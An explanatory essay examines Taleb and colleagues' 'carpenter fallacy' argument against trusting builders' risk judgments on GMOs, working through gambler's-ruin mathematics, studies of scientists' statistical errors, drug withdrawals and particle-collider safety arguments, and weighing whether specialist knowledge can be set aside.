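# The carpenter fallacy: Taleb's argument against asking builders about systemic risk

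## What the carpenter fallacy is and where the term comes from

The carpenter fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an expert in making something is also an expert in the risk of using it. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues coined the name in *The precautionary principle* (2014), where they argued for severe limits on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the lead author, is a former options trader who became a professor at New York University and wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events with extreme consequences.

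Taleb and his co-authors had in mind an exchange in which a risk analyst doubts that GMOs are safe and a defender of the technology asks, "are you a biologist?" They reply that "nobody asks a probabilist dealing with roulette sequences if he is a carpenter". A probabilist is trained in the mathematics of chance, and is the person to ask whether a long evening of roulette will leave a gambler broke. Carpentry skills don't help answer that question. In the same way, they argue, detailed knowledge of biological processes cannot replace rigour about probability.

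Taleb, Read and colleagues have made the argument in a weaker and a stronger form. In the paper, they say that expertise in carpentry cannot *replace* an understanding of long sequences of bets, which leaves open that a careful gambler might want both. Six weeks later, they answered a critical review by the biologist Trevor Charles. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) wrote that talk of carpentry is irrelevant to the risks of gambling and distracts from them, "even though the construction of a roulette wheel involves carpentry". The last clause is a concession, since the paper never mentions who makes the wheel, but the sentence as a whole makes a stronger claim than the paper does, and one that is harder to defend. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) picked out this later wording on his blog as a bit he liked, but added that he did not mean Charles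 was wrong.

The analogy is only about skill. A carpenter gains nothing when gamblers misjudge their odds, and the point would hold even for a perfectly honest one. A builder, meaning a person or company that makes the technology whose risk is in question, often also has a financial stake in the answer. Taleb and his co-authors raise that complaint under the same heading, where they object that the US Food and Drug Administration relies on assurances from Monsanto, the seed company. This is a separate reason for doubt, and it would apply even to a builder who understood probability perfectly.

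### How the paper came about

Taleb made the case before the paper existed, in a July 2013 letter to the environmentalist Stewart Brand in *The Artangel Longplayer Letters* (Taleb, 2013). He wrote that the risk of GMOs "is not local", and that defending them by citing the danger of famine was like urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. The paper repeats the comparison almost word for word.

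By March 2014 a draft by Taleb, the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam and the philosopher Rupert Read was circulating. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb warns of unpredictable dangers from GMOs* said that Taleb "is not a scientist" and that most geneticists would dispute his picture of genetic engineering, which is another form of the question "are you a biologist?" A blog post that August, *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), still referred to Taleb and two co-authors. It called the argument mathematically rigorous, though too absolute, but biologically naive.

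The mathematician Raphael Douady and the complexity researcher Joseph Norman had joined as co-authors by 17 October 2014, the date that *Precautionary principle*, a page of Bar-Yam's New England Complex Systems Institute, gives for the five-author version on the preprint server arXiv. In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, Taleb calls genetic modification a "subplot" that the first version did not discuss. In *The Precautionary Principle*, on the project's website, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues use "GMOs" to mean transgenics (organisms that carry genes transferred from another organism) and still mark the main paper as under revision.

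The carpenter fallacy is the eighth of ten entries in the paper's catalogue of bad arguments against precaution. Most of the others concern what the evidence shows. The "potato fallacy", for instance, is the argument that new crops will spread without environmental disaster because crops from the Americas did so in the Old World. The "Russian roulette fallacy" is the broader error of counting past survival as proof of safety. The carpenter fallacy instead concerns whose judgment should count. A critic could accept everything the authors say about potatoes and still think that a geneticist is the right person to assess a gene.

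### Where the authors want precaution

The precautionary principle, as they state it, requires those who propose an action suspected of causing severe public harm to show that it is safe. They must show this with near-certainty, on scientific grounds, while opponents do not have to demonstrate any harm. Because such a rule would stop most human activity if it applied to everything, they confine it to cases that meet two conditions and call their version "non-naive".

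One condition is that the risk be systemic, meaning that harm can spread through a whole connected system, as a panic does between banks or an infection between travellers. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the error does not spread, and other pedestrians may even learn from it. The worst outcome of systemic risk is ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible, such as a gambler losing his last chip or a species going extinct. A system can rebuild from its undamaged parts after a local disaster, but there may be nothing left to rebuild from once harm has reached every part.

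The other condition is fat tails, a pattern of chance in which rare, very large events account for most of the total harm. Human height has thin tails: if two strangers together measure 4.1 metres, both are probably very tall. Wealth has fat tails, so if two strangers together own a billion dollars, almost certainly one of them owns nearly all of it. The authors draw the boundary at what mathematicians call subexponential distributions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two independent losses from the same distribution, let X be any single loss from it, and let x be some threshold. The distribution is subexponential if

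P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x grows without limit.

The 2 appears because either of the two losses could be the gigantic one, and the other hardly matters. When losses behave this way, an observer can learn little from a long run of mild years about the total damage to come, because most of it will come from an event that has not happened yet.

Crossing the two conditions gives four cases, and the principle governs only one of them.

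| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread through the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

Nuclear power on a small scale falls outside the last box, in the authors' view, despite its reputation. A meltdown can do great damage, but engineers have studied the risks at length and the damage has a limited reach, so a government can sensibly weigh costs against benefits. The exemption depends on quantity: a large enough nuclear industry would come under the principle too, and the authors leave the threshold to direct analysis. (Taleb discloses in the paper a lecture fee from the US nuclear industry's main association in 2011.)

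They argue that GMOs belong in the last box even in small amounts. Modified plants can cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two. They are also nearly everywhere already. In 2014 almost 90% of US corn and 94% of US soybeans were genetically modified, and corn goes into a large share of processed food. The argument for fat tails relies on a contrast between traditional breeding and genetic engineering. Traditional breeding proceeds by small steps, and a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads far. Genetic engineering makes a large change at once, and growers can then plant the result across whole continents without that slow filter. The conclusion about GMOs therefore depends on these claims about biology and farming as much as on probability theory.

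Once a technology is classed as a ruin risk, its benefits no longer count. NECSI describes ruin as an outcome whose harm may be infinite, so that no benefit, however large or likely, can make up for even a small chance of it. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs every finite gain. The dispute is then entirely about whether the technology belongs in that category.

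### The gambler's ruin

The roulette table in the analogy refers to an old problem in probability. A gambler starts with S chips and bets one chip on each spin, winning or losing one chip each time, until the gambler has M chips or none. The problem is to find the chance of ending with none.

Write p for the chance of winning a single bet, q = 1 − p for the chance of losing it, and r for the ratio q/p. When the game is not exactly fair, the answer, which Norton (2022), in *The Gambler's Ruin*, derives in full, is

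P(ruin) = (r^M − r^S) / (r^M − 1).

The derivation uses only the outcome of the next spin. Let P(z) be the chance of ruin for a gambler who holds z chips. After the next spin the gambler has z + 1 chips with probability p or z − 1 with probability q, so P(z) = p·P(z + 1) + q·P(z − 1). Rearranging shows that each step from one value of P to the next is r = q/p times the step before it. The steps therefore form a geometric series, and the known end points, P(0) = 1 and P(M) = 0, determine its sum.

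A European wheel has 37 pockets, of which 18 are red, 18 black and one green. A bet on red therefore wins with p = 18/37 and loses with q = 19/37, which makes r = 19/18, or about 1.056. Take a gambler with 50 chips who wants 100. Then r^50 is about 14.9 and r^100 about 222.9, and the formula gives

P(ruin) = (222.9 − 14.9) / (222.9 − 1) ≈ 0.937.

So the gambler goes broke about 93.7% of the time, compared with 50% in a perfectly fair game. A single bet on this wheel is very nearly fair, with a 51.4% chance of losing, and a gambler who put all 50 chips on red at once would face only that risk. The difference comes entirely from the number of bets. On an American wheel, which has a second green pocket, Norton finds a wider gap, with a 99.49% chance of going broke for a gambler who makes many small bets and 52.63% for one who stakes everything at once.

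In *Gambler's Ruin*, Lehman, Leighton and Meyer explain the result by comparing drift, the gambler's average loss, with the swings caused by luck. The gambler loses an average of 1/37 of a chip per spin, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of spins, while the typical swing grows only with the square root of that number. On the European wheel, both reach 37 chips after about 1,369 spins. After that, the drift is larger than the typical swing, and a gambler who has not been lucky early is unlikely to recover.

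A bigger bankroll hardly improves a gambler's chance of coming out ahead by a given amount. That chance is always less than 1/r raised to the power of that amount, whatever the starting stake. On the European wheel, the chance of gaining 50 chips is below about 6.7%, even for a gambler who starts with a million. Few people would guess this from looking at the wheel, and Lehman and colleagues remark that this mistaken intuition is how casinos stay in business.

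A new technology can still lead to ruin even if, as its defenders will argue, it does more good than harm on average. *Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009) proves that a gambler who keeps playing with no target is certain to go broke unless the odds are strictly favourable. Even with favourable odds, the chance of ruin is r^S, where r is the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it, and S is the starting stake. In one of the paper's examples, a player who wins 60% of the bets but starts with a single dollar goes broke two times out of three. Favourable odds protect a gambler who has enough in reserve to survive the early losses, but a species or a biosphere has no second stake to draw on.

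### Small risks, many times

The roulette gambler loses one chip at a time, so there are no fat tails in the game, and ruin comes from repetition. The danger that the authors fear from GMOs is closer to a bet that almost always pays a little and very occasionally takes everything. Repetition matters there too, and the arithmetic is simpler. If each exposure carries a chance ε of ruin, and the exposures are independent, then the chance of at least one ruin in n exposures is

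1 − (1 − ε)^n.

Let ε be 1 in 10,000, a risk that many people would accept for a single event. The chance of ruin is about 9.5% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 50,000. Each approval would look reasonable to an assessor who judged the exposures one at a time, but approving all 50,000 would almost certainly lead to ruin.

The formula holds only if each exposure carries the same independent risk. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that every product in a class is lethal, and that otherwise none is. Then 50,000 exposures carry the same 1 in 10,000 risk as one. Real technologies probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and where they fall can't be derived from a theorem. The accumulation argument is therefore weaker as a forecast than as a warning against approving risks one at a time.

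The probabilist is used to judging the whole sequence of bets rather than the single bet, and has the tools to do it. The 93.7% depends on the size of the bets, when the gambler plans to quit, and the fact that a gambler with no money left cannot keep playing. A carpenter's training covers none of these. The authors also argue that if an analyst becomes less sure of a model while the expected outcome stays the same, the range of possible outcomes widens in both directions, and more of it falls beyond the point of no return. This barely matters with thin tails, where in their illustration the chance of ruin rises from 10^−40 to 10^−30, but it is worrying with fat tails, where the chance was already substantial. They therefore treat doubt about the science as a reason for more caution. The only number in the roulette calculation that the probabilist does not work out is the 18 in 37, which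 comes from counting the pockets and assuming that the wheel is sound.

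## The case for asking a probabilist and not the builder

Nobody can count the pockets on a genetically modified crop. Taleb and colleagues argue that a geneticist cannot supply the missing odds either, and their argument has four premises:

1. Knowing how a mechanism works is different from knowing how long sequences of small risks behave.
2. Geneticists' knowledge is incomplete even within genetics, and it does not cover most of the developmental, medical and environmental consequences of changing a gene.
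3. Geneticists do not learn in their training to recognise how gaps in knowledge affect risk.
4. Where ruin is possible, nobody can correct an error afterwards. A company can recall a drug, but a recall of something that has already spread everywhere comes too late.

Taleb and his co-authors conclude that a geneticist's assurance cannot settle whether a crop is safe to release, and that answering the question takes someone who is rigorous about probability.

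The gambler's ruin bears out the first premise. The incompleteness of genetics is also easy to grant, but on its own it would be a reason to ask an ecologist or a toxicologist. The case for asking a probabilist depends on the claim about training, because a geneticist who knew how much their own ignorance mattered could say so, and nobody would need a second expert. The claim about training concerns what real scientists can and cannot do, so it needs evidence.

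The paper also compares genetics with bridge-building. Engineers understand the physics of a bridge far better than anyone understands a genome, and they still analyse the risk of collapse separately. This is a fair reason to treat risk analysis as its own task, but the people who do it are usually engineers too, so the example doesn't show that the builder is the wrong person to ask.

Taleb made a related point two years earlier in *Antifragile*, in a passage that the blog Farnam Street quotes. Joe Siegel, a very successful trader in "green lumber", thought it was lumber painted green, when it is freshly cut wood that has not dried. The man who told the story had elaborate theories about commodity prices and went bust. Taleb's green lumber fallacy is the mistake of confusing visible knowledge, such as what the wood is, with the less visible knowledge a trader needs, such as who is buying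 and selling. In both fallacies, people overrate knowledge of the material. But Siegel had shown his skill by making money over many trades, and a probabilist advising on extinction can have no such record.

### Lacking skill and having an interest

These premises do not depend on the builder's financial interest, which is the other reason for doubt. The authors raise that interest elsewhere in the paper too, writing that Monsanto executives are "financially incentivized to focus on quarterly profits" rather than on long-term global effects. They also question the motives of the agricultural companies that promote golden rice, a variety engineered to supply a precursor of vitamin A.

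The passage on the carpenter fallacy mixes complaints about skill with complaints about interest. It begins with biologists and what their training leaves out. By the third paragraph the subject is "scientists from Monsanto and similar companies", whom some advocates trust to provide safe food. The authors then write that proponents who dismiss the very existence of risk show either "poor understanding or blind extrinsically motivated advocacy". The authors do not say whether they are alleging the first, a lack of skill, or the second, an interest in the answer.

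The complaints about builders' skill and about their incentives call for different remedies, since a course in probability would not remove a conflict of interest and independence from the industry would not fill a gap in training. Honest mistakes in published work would support the first complaint, and concealed results would support the second.

### What neuroscientists got wrong

The claim about skill relies on a survey of published research, *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011). The survey looked for papers that concluded two effects were different because one was statistically significant and the other was not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treatment raises a score by 21 points in one group of mice and by 11 in another, and that each figure has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 10. The first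 effect is 2.1 standard errors from zero, which passes the usual threshold for significance of about 2. The second is only 1.1 standard errors from zero and fails. The difference between the groups is 10 points, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. That puts the difference only 0.7 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence that the treatment works better in the first group.

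Of the 513 articles they reviewed from five leading journals, 157 contained a comparison that invited this mistake. The researchers handled it correctly in 78 and incorrectly in 79. In a further 120 articles on cellular and molecular neuroscience, the reviewers found at least 25 containing the mistake and none that used the correct method. In about a third of the 79, however, they were convinced that the correct test would still have supported the researchers' claim.

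Taleb and colleagues predicted that scientists would still be making the mistake ten years later, and the evidence so far supports the prediction. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney (2021), in *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, examined 147 articles from 2019. Fifty-three of them claimed that a treatment or other factor affected males and females differently, but only 16 of those backed the claim with the right test. The sample covered nine disciplines, and only nine of the articles were from neuroscience.

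So specialists can know their subject well and still often reason badly about chance, even in the best journals. It is less clear that probabilists would do better. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret basic statistical results. In one study, 80% of methodology instructors got at least one of six questions wrong, compared with 89.7% of research psychologists. In another, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists answered both of two questions correctly, barely more than the 10.7% of medical doctoral students who did. Blake McShane and David Gal also found that statisticians treat the significance threshold as a line between effect and no effect, according to the abstract that Gelman's blog reproduced in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization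 of Evidence* (2017).

In the *Glossary* of *The Black Swan*, Taleb lists statisticians and "risk 'experts'" among the professionals who are no better at their jobs than anyone else. He also uses the term "ludic fallacy" for studying chance through games and dice, whose rules are known, when the rules of real life are not. The probabilist of the 2014 paper must therefore be rarer than the job title suggests, someone who thinks about fat tails and doubts the model as well as the data. Roulette is an odd example of a problem for such a person, because its rules are known.

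The survey also concerns a very different problem from catastrophic risk. The neuroscientists failed to run a standard test on two effects they had measured, whereas there are no such measurements and no standard test for a ruinous event that has never happened. A direct check of the third premise would give geneticists and probabilists the same problems about rare, accumulating risks and compare their answers, but Taleb and colleagues cite no study of that kind. Moreover, a scientist in the field caught the neuroscientists' mistake. In Leiden Psychology Blog's *Statistical errors in neuroscience*, Nieuwenhuis, a psychologist, recalls noticing it while reviewing two manuscripts and only later asking colleagues, one of them a statistical expert, to help with the survey.

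### The list of medical harms

The paper's other evidence is a table of 18 medical interventions that did unexpected harm, including lobotomy, ear tubes and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The paper claims that every one of them went through "best practices testing" that failed to reveal the harm before widespread use. This can't be true of the whole table, which also contains "obsessive hygiene". The claim is stronger for licensed drugs. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers products withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. In 72% of cases, the evidence supporting withdrawal was anecdotal reports, which fits the view that many harms appear only in use.

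A list of failures doesn't show how often experts fail. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms that the trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. That rate may be tolerable for products that a company can recall, but it would be terrible for products that could cause ruin. But the authors say that most of these harms were local, so the table is little help in judging how often experts overlook a systemic one.

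It also mixes lack of skill with self-interest. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx until 2004, is an example of both. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, Merck compared it with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and the patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, and its investigators suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart, as aspirin does, through a known chemical pathway. This is the best illustration of the carpenter fallacy in the table, because people who understood the mechanism used it to explain away evidence that the drug might be harmful.

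Later events look more like a problem of self-interest. In April 2001, Merck's internal analysis of two trials in Alzheimer's disease showed a significant increase in deaths, which the company neither disclosed to the US Food and Drug Administration nor published promptly, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Merck has denied acting improperly in developing or marketing the drug. Its representative Heinley (2006) called any such suggestion "simply false" in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*. If the account of the internal analysis is right, someone at Merck had done the statistics properly, and the company failed in how it handled the result.

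Some specialists did see the danger, contrary to what Taleb and colleagues suggest. Scientists published warnings about the drug's risks to the heart and urged the FDA to require more safety testing, but the agency required only precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The table also lists encainide and flecainide, two drugs for irregular heartbeat. An early trial of a drug in the same class found nine deaths among patients who took it and one among those on placebo, but nobody published the trial, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. A probabilist could not have taken those deaths into account without seeing the unpublished results.

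### When the safety argument may be wrong

The strongest support for the claim about skill comes from a paper about physics that is older than the term "carpenter fallacy". Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined physicists' assurances that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. They pointed out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

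P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given that A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A), but the public needs to know P(X).

Take an invented case. A report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

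or about 1 in 10 million. This is a hundred times the stated risk, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the world's population when Ord and colleagues wrote, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 650.

Even if the experts refined their calculation until the stated risk fell to 1 in a trillion, the total risk would still be about 1 in 10 million. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even with that figure, the total would be about 1 in 10 million if the chance of a flaw stayed the same.

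Ord and colleagues support the 1 in 1,000 figure with an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. A flaw can lie in the theory, in the model built from it or in the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers were builders working in a hard science who knew that the stakes were high. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

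The closest parallel to the carpenter fallacy is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and one analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw in the argument would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to rule out.

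The physicists' argument did have a flaw, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. This mistake resembles the one that Taleb and colleagues call the Russian roulette fallacy. The corrected estimate of the risk was less than 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original, so the experts had been right about the danger despite the flaw in their argument.

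Ord and colleagues explicitly set fraud aside, so their case does not depend on anyone being dishonest. They do warn that wanting a particular answer can bias a model, and they apply this to protesters who expect danger as well as to advocates who expect safety.

They do not suggest ignoring the physicists. The hardest number to estimate in their formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the safety argument fails, and it cannot be estimated from probability theory alone. They ask for an interdisciplinary group with "expertise beyond theoretical physics", and they recommend backing up one safety argument with others that do not depend on it. In the invented case, a second, independent argument with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would cut the chance that both fail to 1 in a million. If the risk when both fail were still 1 in 10,000, the total risk would fall to about 1.1 in a billion, close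 to the original claim.

The LHC's safety analysis had this layered form. A probabilist could explain why its three arguments were better than one, but finding them required knowledge of physics. Physicists argued first that any black holes the machine made would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have proved harmless. If that argument also failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

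## The case that the builder's knowledge cannot be left out

Roulette needs someone who knows the wheel, much as the argument about black holes needed physicists.

### The odds come from the wheel

The gambler who starts with 50 chips and bets on red until reaching 100 goes broke 93.7% of the time, but only if the wheel is sound. Suppose that a loose partition or a worn bearing makes red win 19 times in 37 instead of 18. Then r, the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it, falls from 19/18 to 18/19. That makes r^50 about 0.067 and r^100 about 0.0045, and the same formula gives

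P(ruin) = (0.0045 − 0.0670) / (0.0045 − 1) ≈ 0.063.

The flaw raises the chance of winning a single bet by less than three percentage points, but it cuts the chance of ruin from 93.7% to about 6.3%. The formula works equally well for both wheels, so it can't be used to tell which one is in play. A probabilist who assumed without checking that the chance of winning was 18 in 37 would advise the gambler against a very good bet.

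A probabilist could reply that counting the wheel's results is enough to find the flaw without a carpenter. After about 1,369 spins, a bias of this size amounts to two standard errors, enough to count as significant.

Joseph Jagger, a Yorkshire textile businessman, is the best-known person to have profited from biased roulette wheels by recording their results. Accounts of his visit to Monte Carlo disagree about the date (1873 or about 1881) and the winnings (£65,000 or £80,000). *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (Small and Tse, 2012) retells a version in which he and six assistants logged every spin at six tables for five weeks and found a different bias in each wheel. When the casino moved the wheels between tables, Jagger learned to recognise them by their physical features and went on winning. The casino finally stopped him by rearranging the partitions between the pockets. Jagger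 found the biases by counting, but he had to tell the wheels apart to keep exploiting them, and the casino needed a carpenter's skills to stop him.

Counting also depends on good records. The statistician Karl Pearson found large biases in roulette results too, but apparently only because the journalists he had hired to collect them were lazy.

Small and Tse tested how much a gambler can gain from the physics of a sound roulette wheel. The ball circles the rim until it slows to a fixed speed and drops, and casinos traditionally accept bets while it is still moving. By timing the ball and the wheel by hand, they picked the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 trials. That is a return of 18% on each stake, compared with a loss of 2.7% for a random bet. With so few trials, luck alone would do as well nearly 15% of the time. They also recorded 700 spins with a camera above the wheel, and the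 ball landed in the predicted pocket significantly more often than expected by chance. For 30 of the 37 pockets, however, the results were within the range expected from luck.

A slight tilt in a roulette wheel makes prediction much easier, because the ball then tends to leave the rim on one side. The mathematician Edward Thorp reported in 1969 that a tilt of 0.2 degrees was enough and that about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied had one. He claimed a return of 15% on such wheels, or 44% with a pocket-sized computer. A carpenter with a good spirit level could find the tilt in a minute.

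A gambler can estimate the odds at roulette by watching thousands of spins without betting, but a species goes extinct only once, so nobody can estimate its odds of extinction that way. Taleb and his co-authors themselves say that evidence of ruin arrives too late to be useful. This rules out counting outcomes, the probabilist's best way to estimate the odds without the carpenter, and leaves studying the mechanism as the only way to learn about them.

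### Fat Tony and the coin

In one of Taleb's own stories, the better judge is the one who suspects the equipment. The story appears in *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, a draft chapter of *The Black Swan*. Taleb tells two invented characters to assume that a coin is fair, says it has just come up heads 99 times in a row, and asks them the chance of tails on the next throw. Dr John, an engineer who works as an actuary, says one half. Fat Tony, a streetwise dealer in property and gas stations, says no more than 1%, because "the coin gotta be loaded". Taleb sides with Tony.

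The arithmetic supports Tony. A fair coin produces 99 heads in a row about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. Suppose he started out believing that only one coin in a billion has two heads. After 30 heads he should think a two-headed coin about as likely as a fair one, and after 99 he should be practically certain that the coin has two heads.

Dr John resembles the probabilist in the roulette analogy because he calculates correctly from the odds he is given. Defenders of the analogy can fairly reply that Tony is the better probabilist because he doubts the model, and that he can do so without knowing anything about metal. But Tony has seen 99 throws and has long experience of working out who is being fooled. Before the first throw, he would have had to examine the coin to judge whether it was fair.

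The same chapter also has an example that supports Taleb's argument. A Las Vegas casino had spent heavily on gambling theory and surveillance, but its largest losses and near misses had nothing to do with gambling. It lost about $100 million when a tiger maimed the star of its main show. The performer knew the tiger better than anyone else did, having reared it and let it sleep in his bedroom, yet nobody had suspected that it would turn on him.

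### Whether the harm can spread

Someone has to decide whether a crop can cause ruin before applying a ruin formula to it. The biologist Trevor Charles asked Taleb and his co-authors how scientific analysis tells global risks from local ones, and whether they had examples of mechanisms. They replied that many of his requests for citations fell under the carpenter fallacy, and that mathematical arguments "do not require biological citations". But they answered this question by citing studies of how harm spreads in financial markets, power grids and epidemics, and by arguing that human activity now links ecosystems that used to be far apart.

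The paper defends Taleb's argument better than the label does. Taleb and colleagues say that an analyst can establish whether a system is connected enough for harm to spread without knowing what the harm will be. This is often true. A health minister who knows nothing about a virus can still see that a busy airport will help it spread.

A connection isn't enough to make harm spread. If each case of a disease causes 0.9 new cases on average, an outbreak that begins with one person ends after an average of about ten cases. If each causes 1.1, the outbreak can grow until it runs short of people to infect. That rate depends on the germ as well as on the flights that carry it. For a transplanted gene, spread depends on how often the crop crosses with wild relatives and how well the offspring survive, which a botanist would need to assess.

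The blog post *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* makes a similar objection using an example from Taleb and his co-authors. They point out that a fall from ten metres injures a person far more than ten falls from one metre, and that small shocks below some threshold do no lasting damage. The post compares each new GMO to a fall of one foot. It argues that even invasive species, which are far riskier, can devastate an ecosystem without making it collapse, because a new balance develops. In their response to Charles, Taleb and his co-authors say that invasive species are dangerous because they enter ecosystems that evolved without them, and that every ecosystem evolved without GMOs. Either side could be right, but a theorem about gambling cannot settle how ecosystems behave.

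Charles also asked which techniques counted as genetic modification. The authors replied that they meant targeted changes to an organism's genes, made to produce an intended effect. This definition excludes mutation breeding, in which breeders use chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations and keep the useful ones. The authors then cited a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences that ranked mutation breeding as the most likely of 12 techniques to have unintended effects.

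The next three places all went to forms of genetic engineering, as the authors pointed out. But a fourth form, which uses a soil bacterium to transfer genes between closely related species, ranked as less likely to cause surprises than crossing those species conventionally. The ranking therefore doesn't divide the techniques where the paper does. On the project's website, Taleb and colleagues nevertheless put transgenics in a "distinct risk class" from conventional breeding.

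They gave reasons for departing from the ranking. They said the Academy was thinking of genetic effects, while they were more worried about effects on whole organisms and ecosystems. They added that a gene from a distant species immediately affects how other genes work, which a small mutation may not do, and that heavily mutated plants may fail to thrive before they can become dangerous. These reasons may be good, but they are biological, so a geneticist is the natural person to check them.

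### The nuclear exemption

Taleb and his co-authors again depend on specialists when they exempt small-scale nuclear power from the precautionary principle, because their reasons rest on work by people who understand reactors and radiation. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, finds the exemption curious. He writes that if the argument about GMOs is right, it must also cover new diseases from animals, conventional plant breeding, artificial intelligence and much else.

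Lusk also objects that the argument has no control group. A farmer who gives up GMOs will grow something else, in some other way, and that has risks too, so what matters is how much risk GMOs add or remove. He is less convincing when he replaces "damage" with "benefits" in a summary of the argument, to show that the same logic makes some enormous benefit inevitable. Ruin differs from a great benefit because people can't go on taking risks after it. But this answers Lusk only if ruin is really possible, which is the point in dispute.

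Taleb and his co-authors could defend the exemption by saying that physics is a more complete science than genetics, as they do when they compare genes with bridges. This argument is respectable, but it is also a judgement about how much to trust each group of specialists, which would make no sense if specialist knowledge were irrelevant.

In his reply to critics, Taleb accepts as rational any argument that a particular field has thin tails or no systemic effects. He complains that most critics have made other arguments, such as that progress requires risk. So he leaves room for a biologist who can explain why a modified crop could not do unlimited damage. The precautionary principle even requires such an explanation, since nobody can show that a technology is safe without knowing how it works.

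On the Parrott Lab website, the plant scientist Wayne Parrott takes the feared disaster to be one in which modified genes make a crop so attractive that farmers plant it all over the world, and then a disease destroys it and people starve. He replies that no plant species grows everywhere, because each variety has to suit the local temperature, soil and day length. Adapting a crop to a single region takes far more genes than anyone has ever seen move between plants. Most plant diseases are also confined to particular conditions, and farmers can protect a crop with chemicals while breeders develop resistant varieties. Parrott adds that if such a plant were possible, conventional breeding should be able to produce it too.

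This is strong evidence against one route to ruin. Taleb and his co-authors also worry about routes nobody has thought of, including harm to human health, which neither Parrott's list nor any other could rule out. But if they reject every argument that deals only with known mechanisms, their offer to accept a rational case for safety means very little.

### A way to dismiss specialists

Parrott also dismisses the authors as "mathematicians with no background in biology". The other side can use the carpenter fallacy in the same way, to dismiss subject experts. One reader of Gelman's blog called it "a mechanism to instantly dismiss anyone with actual domain knowledge", and added that such knowledge is irrelevant only for an idealised wheel. Another asked how a disagreement about which risks are systemic could end if expertise in the subject did not count.

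Gelman was more sympathetic. He agreed that risks that strike everyone at once, such as a global war, need different treatment from risks such as car crashes. But he felt "unmoored" in the argument about GMOs and was wary of appeals to the burden of proof, which reminded him of looking at only one side of a bet.

One defender in the same discussion said that the paper's rule operates at a higher level than specialist knowledge, but that specialists are essential for deciding whether the rule applies. On this reading, the argument ranks kinds of expertise without excluding any. That fits the paper's weaker version of the argument better than the stronger version in the response to Charles. But if biologists decide whether a crop poses a risk of ruin, everything else in the argument depends on their decision, so it is odd to rank their expertise lower.

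Each side accuses the other of what Ballantyne (2018) calls epistemic trespassing, which means experts passing judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skill. The first example in *Epistemic Trespassing* is the chemist Linus Pauling, a double Nobel laureate who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. The risk of trespassing is greatest with what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Whether GMOs could cause ruin is one of these. A geneticist trespasses by going from "I know of no mechanism" to "the risk is negligible", which is a claim about probability. So does a probabilist who declares that GMOs have fat tails, because that claim depends on biology.

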